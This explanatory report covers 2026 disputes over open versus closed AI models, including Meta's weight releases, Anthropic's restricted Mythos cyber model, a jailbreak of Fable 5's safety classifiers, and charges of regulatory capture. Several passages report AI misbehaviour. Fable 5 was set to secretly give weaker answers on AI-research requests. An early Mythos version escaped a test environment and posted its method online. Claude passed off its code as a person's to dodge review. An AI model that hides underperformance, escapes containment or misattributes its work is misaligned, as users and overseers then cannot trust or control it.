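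The main reply is that openness helps reckless people as well as honest ones. Alexander made this point in 2015 using the example of Dr. Amoral, and Hibbard had tried to answer it in 2008 by predicting that well-meaning developers would win the race. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a sufficiently capable model to start a pandemic. If 1,000 employees have the full model, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them is such a person, whereas a million people who download it would include about ten.

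If ten people in a million use an open model to do harm, the other 999,990 may be able to stop them, depending on the threat. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave an example from computer security in a September 2026 interview, published in Chinese in 华尔街见闻's *扎克伯格谈Muse*. He said that when the AI company Hugging Face discovered a break-in to its systems, it turned to open models because it could not get some relevant closed ones. He argued that far more than a hundred institutions need that kind of protection. His argument is good for software, where each defender can repair its own systems, but weaker for pandemics, because vaccines take much longer than patches.

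Alexander pointed out that people without enormous computing power can use an open model but not improve on it, so they still depend on a rich developer to publish the next one.

Some critics oppose both closed and open superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path would end in "human replacement and disempowerment", and called on governments to help pause advanced AI development. A pause would prevent companies from gaining that power, but it would need much stronger government control than Howard could accept.

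### Meta's change of policy

Meta was the largest company to make the case for openness. In July 2024, Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside the weights of Llama 3.1. He used all three arguments. TIME quotes his claim that open source would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep small bad actors in check. He said Meta could afford to be open because, unlike its closed competitors, its business did not depend on selling access to models.

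A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence, according to *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to* (Nolan, 2025). *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that the Llama models had underwhelmed Silicon Valley. Meta hired a new research team and began to favour models that it could keep private and charge people to use, which removed the commercial reason for openness that Zuckerberg had given in 2024.

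Meta partly reversed course on 10 August 2026, when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. The same day, in *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called "balance of power" the foundation of safety and rejected the idea that extreme concentration of power was the only safe path. ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) that he also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

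His policy was narrower than his argument. In the September interview he said that Meta would open some of its models and that a profit-making company could keep part of its advanced technology to itself. In October Meta launched its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Days later it published the weights of the less advanced Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

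Muse Spark Open is still a substantial release. It has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta gave it extra safety training and judged that it met its own conditions for release. But Meta promised to publish the full evaluation report later, so outsiders could not check that judgement in detail before the release became irreversible. The licence also limits commercial use.

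This compromise gives researchers much of what they need, because they can study the inner workings of a large and fairly recent model. It does less to spread power. If Zuckerberg is right that a few institutions should not control the strongest AI, Meta's exclusive control of Muse Wonder adds to the concentration of power he objects to.

Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The board might use those powers to stop a dangerous release, but it could not use them to make Meta publish anything. A society that relied on open models to limit the power of AI companies would therefore need several independent suppliers. Some exist, though any of them could change its policy as Meta did. Reflection AI and several Chinese companies publish weights, and Kitson reports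 that the French company Mistral has released Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

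## What happened when labs restricted their strongest models in 2026?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at attacking software that the company would not offer it to the public. About 50 organisations got access. In June, Anthropic released a public version with some abilities blocked. By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their strongest new models at all.

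### What Mythos Preview could do

A flaw in a program does little harm until someone writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. Anthropic's earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview could do both, and could combine several flaws into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model.

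*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic tested the model on real software. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then examined different files, running the program to check suspected flaws, and a final copy discarded trivial findings.

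One flaw was in FFmpeg, a video library that most large video services use. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table showing which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table uses the number 65,535 to mark parts that belong to no slice. Ordinary video never has that many slices, but an attacker can build a frame with a slice numbered 65,535. The program then treats empty space as part of the picture and writes data where it shouldn't. The flaw was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Anthropic did not rate it as critical, because an attacker would struggle to do more than crash the program.

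| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Complete takeovers, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs | 0 | 10 |
| Known flaws reproduced on the CyberGym benchmark | 66.6% | 83.1% |

The Firefox figure counts 181 successful attempts, not 181 separate ways into the browser, and those attempts reused a set of flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. The ten takeovers are more worrying because those programs were fully up to date.

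Mythos Preview gained these abilities through general improvements in coding and reasoning, not because Anthropic had trained it specifically for them. Other developers could expect their models to gain them too, so withholding Mythos Preview could give defenders some time but could not keep the abilities rare.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use that time through Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source programs.

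Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days. Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally. It hoped to offer models of similar strength once it had better safeguards, which it would first test on a weaker model.

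Programmers can often patch a flaw within weeks, but when Anthropic announced the project, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them to avoid overwhelming maintainers, which slowed the process.

Mythos Preview could also write exploits for flaws that were already public but not yet widely patched, so an attacker with a similar model could study each new fix and then attack anyone who had not installed it. AISI later estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, which suggests that organisations that were slow to update had little time.

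### Better evidence than for GPT-2

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because of possible misuse that it had not measured. With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic could point to flaws in real programs, and outsiders could inspect the few that maintainers had already fixed. AISI also tested the model and called it a step up over earlier leading models, in an evaluation that OODA Loop reposted as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

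Other programmers had noticed a change in AI-written security reports without using Mythos. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said the reports had been amusingly bad until about a month earlier, when "the world switched", according to The Decoder. The programmer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he expected that the caution was justified this time.

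Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws was harder to check. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues estimated from this sample that the rest included more than a thousand critical flaws. The sample may not have been representative, because Anthropic sent the most serious reports to reviewers first.

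For some unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a hash of its report, which is a short string of characters calculated from the text. Changing the report changes the string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the report. When Anthropic later publishes the report, readers can calculate its hash and confirm that the company already had it in April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing evidence afterwards, but readers still can't tell how many of its other findings were wrong.

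Several security experts were sceptical. Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" in Schneier on Security's *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, complained that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing security tools. She added, in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, that withholding the model made it harder for experts to check the company's claims.

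Her first complaint is only partly fair. Most of the flaws were errors in how programs use memory, and a standard tool can automatically confirm that such errors are real. Carlini and colleagues said they had found no false positives in FFmpeg. But they gave no overall false-positive rate, and one old flaw that automated tests had missed is not a systematic comparison.

Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system built around a model mattered more than the model itself. His company, AISLE, which sells a rival system, gave small open-weight models some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and they recovered much of the same analysis. However, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AISLE had told the models which code to examine and given them hints. Recognising a flaw in a marked passage is much easier than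 finding it in a whole program.

AISLE's test suggests that experts could accomplish much with weaker models by organising the search themselves. If so, restricting Mythos Preview mainly hindered people without that expertise, who had the most to gain from the model. For example, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working exploit the next morning.

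The model also found less in some programs than the publicity might suggest. According to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), it found only one vulnerability in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Stenberg's team had spent years checking the code and making it more secure, so most of the danger may be in programs that get less attention.

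### One model, two versions

Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were strong enough for a public release. On 9 June it offered a new model in two versions, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026). The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, without the safeguards on cyber work, and everyone else could buy Fable 5. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier.

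Separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests to Fable 5. If they detect cyber work, biology, chemistry or an attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but the effect varied widely between users. Someone drafting contracts might never notice the classifiers, while a biologist would trigger them constantly, because most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus. In one test, Mythos 5 did better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shells of viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus, so scientists working on gene therapy lost one of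 the abilities most useful to them. Anthropic planned to give a small number of biologists a version without the biology safeguards.

Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of testing in an outside contest had produced no universal jailbreak, a method that removes the safeguards across a wide range of requests, but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely.

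### The hidden limit on AI research

One of Fable 5's restrictions applied to requests for help with building a leading language model, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well and without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, and Willison (2026) reprinted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

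Anthropic feared that Fable would help other developers build powerful AI without adequate safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the most reckless developers to ignore them. Anthropic could weaken the model's answers by changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal activity as it responded, or training it slightly further. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

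The protest began within hours and included people who usually agreed with Anthropic about safety. Goldman (2026) collected several reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried to do the same, which would increase its power without stopping the advance of AI.

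Howard's objection applies to any limit on AI research help, visible or not. Hiding the limit created a further problem, because a researcher who gets a refusal can use another tool, but one who unknowingly gets bad advice may waste weeks on it or abandon a good idea. Despite the low rate, anyone who got a poor answer about AI could suspect that Anthropic had weakened it. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hamper people using AI to study cancer. The limit was probably too narrow to affect many of them, but they couldn't tell whether it had affected their answers.

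Anthropic apologised on 10 June and said it would make the limit visible. The company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. It called choosing the hidden one "the wrong tradeoff" (statement reprinted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

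Anthropic kept the restriction. Its *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, says that requests for help with frontier AI development now go to an Opus model and that users see a notice, as they do for cyber work and biology. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review, defended the company's right to refuse such help but called the secrecy a serious mistake.

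Critics could object so quickly only because Anthropic had described the policy in its system card. Otherwise, an outsider would have had to show that a few mediocre answers were deliberately mediocre, which would have been very difficult.

### Why the models went offline

Anthropic switched off both models, Fable and Mythos, the day after it revised the system card. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, it had received a US Commerce Department directive that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from accessing them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

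The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company argued that recalling a model over such a narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general rule, stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

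Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If those results are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. But it showed that the classifiers could miss a kind of request they were supposed to catch, and officials could not immediately know whether a more dangerous method would follow.

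Some observers suspected a political motive. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Ball said he could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, blamed the company's own warnings, arguing that if a firm keeps describing its product as a weapon, a government will eventually believe it.

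The reporting establishes that the jailbreak prompted the directive, but not whether hostility to Anthropic made officials respond more harshly. Officials lifted the directive on terms that were mostly about security. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on assessing AI models.

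Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft considers four things:

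- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can find it.

Amazon's method would score low on the first two. An agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown, but companies are helping to write the scale that will be used to judge their own products.

Customers had lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of something that other people had done with it.

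### OpenAI's approach and the later versions

OpenAI also set up access programmes for cyber work, and Schneier noted in April that it was restricting a model comparable to Mythos Preview. But by June it had made GPT-5.5 publicly available. AISI ranked that model's advance in cyber skills, along with Mythos Preview's, among the largest it had seen. The public could therefore get a strong cyber model from OpenAI despite Anthropic's restraint, and attackers only had to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

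Anthropic gradually replaced its hand-picked list with an application process, which lets more defenders get access but still leaves Anthropic to decide who qualifies. On 6 October it launched three tiers of access for security professionals, who could apply for models with fewer blocks, including Mythos 5.1. It kept the same division between general access and access by application when it released the 5.2 versions on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* says that anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

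### Models that stay inside

On 24 November the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had struggled to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

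OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The Decoder reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, during internal use, escaped a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its method on public websites. The Fable 5 system card lists another incident, in which Claude tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. A company that uses such a model to write its software and build its next model may come to depend on work that nobody has checked properly.

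Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it and is a sensible precaution when the developer cannot reliably block dangerous requests. But thieves may still steal the weights, and the company gets sole use of the most capable AI. Outsiders also lose the chance to find problems. The public learned within hours that Fable 5 had hidden limits, but it would have had no reason to examine a model it could not use.

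Outsiders have little right to information about such models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish information about a new model when they make it available to others. For models they use only internally, developers must send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments, but the state does not have to publish these summaries. Anthropic has promised the government early access for testing before a broad release, so it is unclear whether the government would get access to a model that the company never plans to release broadly. Fortune broke the news of Mythos in March after a data leak, weeks before Anthropic announced it.

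A company could disclose much more without explaining how to build the model. It could say that it has a system much more capable than its public ones, what dangerous things the system can do, whether the system has escaped from a test, and what work the company trusts it with. Such an announcement might encourage competitors, as Bostrom warned. That is a reason to give some details only to independent inspectors, but a weak reason to tell the public nothing, since competitors already expect stronger models and employees are talking to reporters.

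## Does secrecy in the name of safety serve the leading companies?

A company that keeps its strongest model to itself gets exclusive use of it, whatever its reason. Since 2023, critics have also accused AI companies of exaggerating the danger to get governments to hold back their competitors, especially those that publish weights. They call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory, as writing that regulation is generally "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit.

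### Three versions of the charge

In a June 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that governments should not let big AI companies form a "cartel insulated from market competition due to incorrect claims of AI risk", according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*. The next month he compared calls for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition, Fortune (2023) reported. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they believed it was ruining America, while bootleggers stood to get rich by selling it illegally.

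Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said more bluntly that autumn that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Yann LeCun of Meta agreed with Ng, but told Geoffrey Hinton that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to lock up AI research, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

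By 2025, Anthropic was the main target. In October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

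These accusations combine three claims:

1. The companies do not believe in the risks they cite.
2. They believe in the risks but choose remedies that suit them.
3. The remedies favour them whatever anyone intends.

Ng accused the companies of bad faith, but LeCun's remark to Hinton would be true even if everyone involved were honest. Showing that a company's leaders are sincere therefore answers Ng's accusation but not LeCun's remark.

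### Do the companies believe their own warnings?

The argument that some AI research is too dangerous to publish is older than the companies' products, and Ben Goertzel was already disputing it in 2010. Many people who make it today have no stake in the labs and criticise them. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which the leading labs are trying to build.

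The existence of independent advocates shows that companies did not invent the fear of AI, but companies could still exploit it. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, argued in 2023 that Big Tech was using a "quasi-religious ideology" about extinction to promote its products.

*Reverse regulatory capture*, a LessWrong post, suggests checking what people said before they had a profit motive. OpenAI's founders do fairly well on this test. Before the organisation existed, Altman already planned to withhold some of its work. In a private email in January 2016, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, Sutskever gave the danger of a hard takeoff as a reason to share less. But people who sincerely fear a technology can still have another reason for keeping a particular secret. In 2023, Sutskever said competition mattered more than safety in the decision to withhold details of GPT-4.

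Employees' statements are also evidence. On 28 July 2026, staff of leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Clark, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A slowdown could cost many of them money. However, the letter did not commit anyone to slowing down, and a slowdown that applied to everyone might also protect the leading companies.

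The *Financial Times* counted how often the two largest closed labs talked about risk, regulation or restrictions in 2026. Anthropic and Amodei used 5 words on these subjects per 1,000, and OpenAI and Altman used 0.6, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). If warnings were simply a good way to sell closed models, OpenAI had much the same reason to issue them. Anthropic's warnings may also have hurt it, since critics said they helped provoke the June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The count is an imperfect measure of fear, because Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon that year and had more restrictions to talk about.

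The claim that the companies invented or do not believe in the risks is therefore the weakest of the three.

### What the companies lobbied for

Most large AI companies lobbied against strict safety rules, which is not what we would expect if they wanted such rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and Anthropic gave only qualified support after amendments. *Reverse regulatory capture* quotes a passage saying that OpenAI lobbied the European Union not to classify GPT as "high risk", a classification that would have brought stricter duties. Google and Microsoft wanted Europe to regulate the businesses that use general-purpose models rather than the developers, according to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023).

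For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts from government, universities and think tanks. Most of the experts feared that companies would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those gave reasons to doubt that this was happening. A think-tank executive said AI developers were not yet seeking protection from competitors because they had not found a way to make money. An economist said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

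The executive's reason is now out of date. The interviews took place in January and February 2024. By August 2026 Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, so it now has a very large business to protect.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of corporate influence in 100 articles published around European negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases. One of the two most common kinds was companies shaping the public story, mainly by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. The articles cover what their writers noticed, so the sample could easily miss private requests for rules that hurt a competitor.

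Private requests matter because companies do not always ask for the same things in public and in private. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are often much less supportive in private. Some labs may also have privately lobbied for restrictions. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, an anonymous source told Axios in July 2026 that leading AI labs or their allies approached the Trump administration every three to five months with a proposal to ban open-source models. If true, this would be the best evidence for Sacks's charge. But it comes from one unnamed person, who did not say which labs were involved or who counted as an ally.

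Anthropic is the hardest case, because it has asked for more regulation than its competitors. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, it has supported state AI laws and proposed a regulator, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that would screen advanced models before release. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, because they would have to spend little more while their competitors caught up. Anthropic had published its own safety policy by 2023, two years before California required large developers to publish one. That fits the staffer's explanation, but a company that thought its precautions were necessary and wanted everyone to take them would act the same way.

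Secrecy gives companies another kind of influence, because officials who know little about a model have to rely on its developer to explain the dangers and suggest the rules. One expert told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI's decision to disclose so little about GPT-4 was an example of a company using what it knows to shape policy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that regulatory capture "need not be a corrupt" process. Honest officials may adopt a company's view because nobody else has enough information to offer a different one.

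Opponents of regulation have interests too. Wei and colleagues questioned whether some companies' accusations of regulatory capture were sincere, citing statements by Andreessen and LeCun among others. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article calling for policy based on scientific evidence and found that five of its seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was a vice president at Meta and another a co-founder of Databricks.

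### Who bears the cost of compliance?

Safety rules can favour large companies even if those companies never ask for them. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since a small developer may need the same tests, lawyers and reports as a large one. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* cites analysts who believed that Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, had helped large technology companies in this way. They also believed this was why Google's chief executive praised the law as a model for AI regulation.

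Exempting small developers can remove part of this advantage. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed transparency rules for companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in research and capital spending. Suppose that complying with a set of rules costs every developer $5 million a year:

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Covered under Anthropic's revenue threshold? |
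|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | No |
| $150 million | 3.3% | Yes |
| $65 billion | 0.008% | Yes |

The exemption would protect the smallest company, but the middle one would pay a share of its revenue more than 400 times the biggest company's. But $5 million is unlikely to stop a developer that can afford a billion-dollar training run. Delay might do more harm. Sacks warned in August 2026 that a "DMV for AI", named after the American agencies that license drivers, would create long queues for testing. A large company could sell its older models while it waited, but a new company might have nothing else to sell.

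In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict rules on food safety and labour. He accepted that large chains probably find it easier to comply, but thought the rules still left the public better off. The comparison works better as an argument for regulation in general than as a reply to Sacks, because a restaurant costs far less to open than an AI laboratory, and losing one competitor among thousands hardly matters.

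Exemptions for small firms also do little to protect the open models that compete most directly with the leading labs, because those models are capable enough that a mandatory test would cover them. If the tester first removed a model's safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, an open model might fail while an equally capable closed model passed, because the closed model's developer could monitor and block users. There would be a good safety reason for this difference, but the rule would also remove some of the closed labs' strongest competitors.

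Whether this would be capture depends on how dangerous the open model was, not only on who profits. Wei and colleagues count an outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. If a model would give many people the means to cause a pandemic, blocking it serves the public even if Anthropic's sales rise. If the danger is small, blocking it mainly protects companies that sell closed models.

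### The letter of July 2026

The dispute intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and American officials considered restricting Chinese open models. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia put it together, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), though Willison says Microsoft guided it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X, writing that the world needs both closed and open frontier models.

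The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices for every task. They said open weights also increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They admitted that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought relying on a few closed models was also dangerous, because those models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power.

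Many of the signatories would make or save money if open models spread. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* had more names by August, including several of those below:

| Signatories | Their business | What open weights offer them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Chips | More organisations that need hardware to run models |
| Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave | Rented computing power | Customers who run open models on their machines |
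| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Investment in start-ups | Cheaper models for the companies they fund |
| Box, DoorDash, ServiceNow | Products and services that use AI | Lower prices and a choice of supplier |
| Meta, Mistral, Reflection AI | AI models | Freedom to keep publishing their own weights |

Amazon's cloud service also sells Claude, so the company profits from both kinds of model. The State of AI observed that any rule that narrows what the service can offer is bad for Amazon.

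Having an interest in the outcome does not make the signatories' arguments wrong, and the same is true of Anthropic's warnings. A few of the signatories had also supported openness for years. Mozilla organised its statement on openness in 2023, and EleutherAI's volunteers began publishing models in 2021. By the test in *Reverse regulatory capture*, their support is better evidence of conviction than Nvidia's.

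OpenAI and Google were not among the letter's first 25 signatories, but both signed over the weekend after their absence drew attention. By early August the letter had 235 signatories. The two companies had signed a warning about concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models while their own businesses still depended on closed models. The letter did not require anyone to publish weights, so they gave up little by signing. Both had also released some smaller open-weight models, which may have made the decision easier. Their late signatures are stronger evidence that they wanted to avoid criticism than that they had changed their minds about safety.

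Anthropic still refused to sign. Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the "entire tech industry (save for Anthropic)" now supported open-source AI (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*). The refusal brought Anthropic a good deal of hostility, but it also matched the company's commercial interest, since Anthropic had never released an open-weight model.

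### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website, which said the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military domination or repression. He argued that such a government could train its model in secret, so it hardly mattered whether Chinese companies published weights. He also feared that people would use AI for cyber or biological attacks, but argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop the attackers. He admitted that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

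Amodei instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter and his reply agree on more than the argument around them suggested:

| Subject | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Banning open weights | Opposed | Opposed to a ban on the whole category |
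| Access and customer control | Open weights improve both | Agreed |
| Competition | Open weights strengthen it | Agreed for at least some uses |
| Developing safeguards | Easier when many people can examine a model | The opposite is at least as likely |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Attackers may gain more, especially in biology |
| Testing | Evaluation, with protections tied to "demonstrated harms" | Mandatory tests before release |
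| Distillation | Usually legitimate; use targeted measures against unlawful copying | Use targeted measures against industrial-scale operations |
| Chip exports | Not mentioned | No powerful chips for China |

The most important difference is when a government should act. Waiting for demonstrated harm works better for fraud than for Amodei's example of a virus turned into a weapon, because the first demonstrated harm from such a virus may be the catastrophe itself. His tests would come before any harm, but they would achieve little unless a government could block the models that failed, so his position allows bans on particular open models.

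The two sides' commercial interests also conflict over selling chips to China. A ban would reduce Nvidia's sales, and it would slow the Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's.

In a reply to Amodei in Techdirt on 29 July, Mike Masnick said he thought Amodei wanted to ban everything that made open models good. Masnick argued that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He thought chip controls had their own problems but at least did not target a business model. He feared that mandatory tests would become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies could afford.

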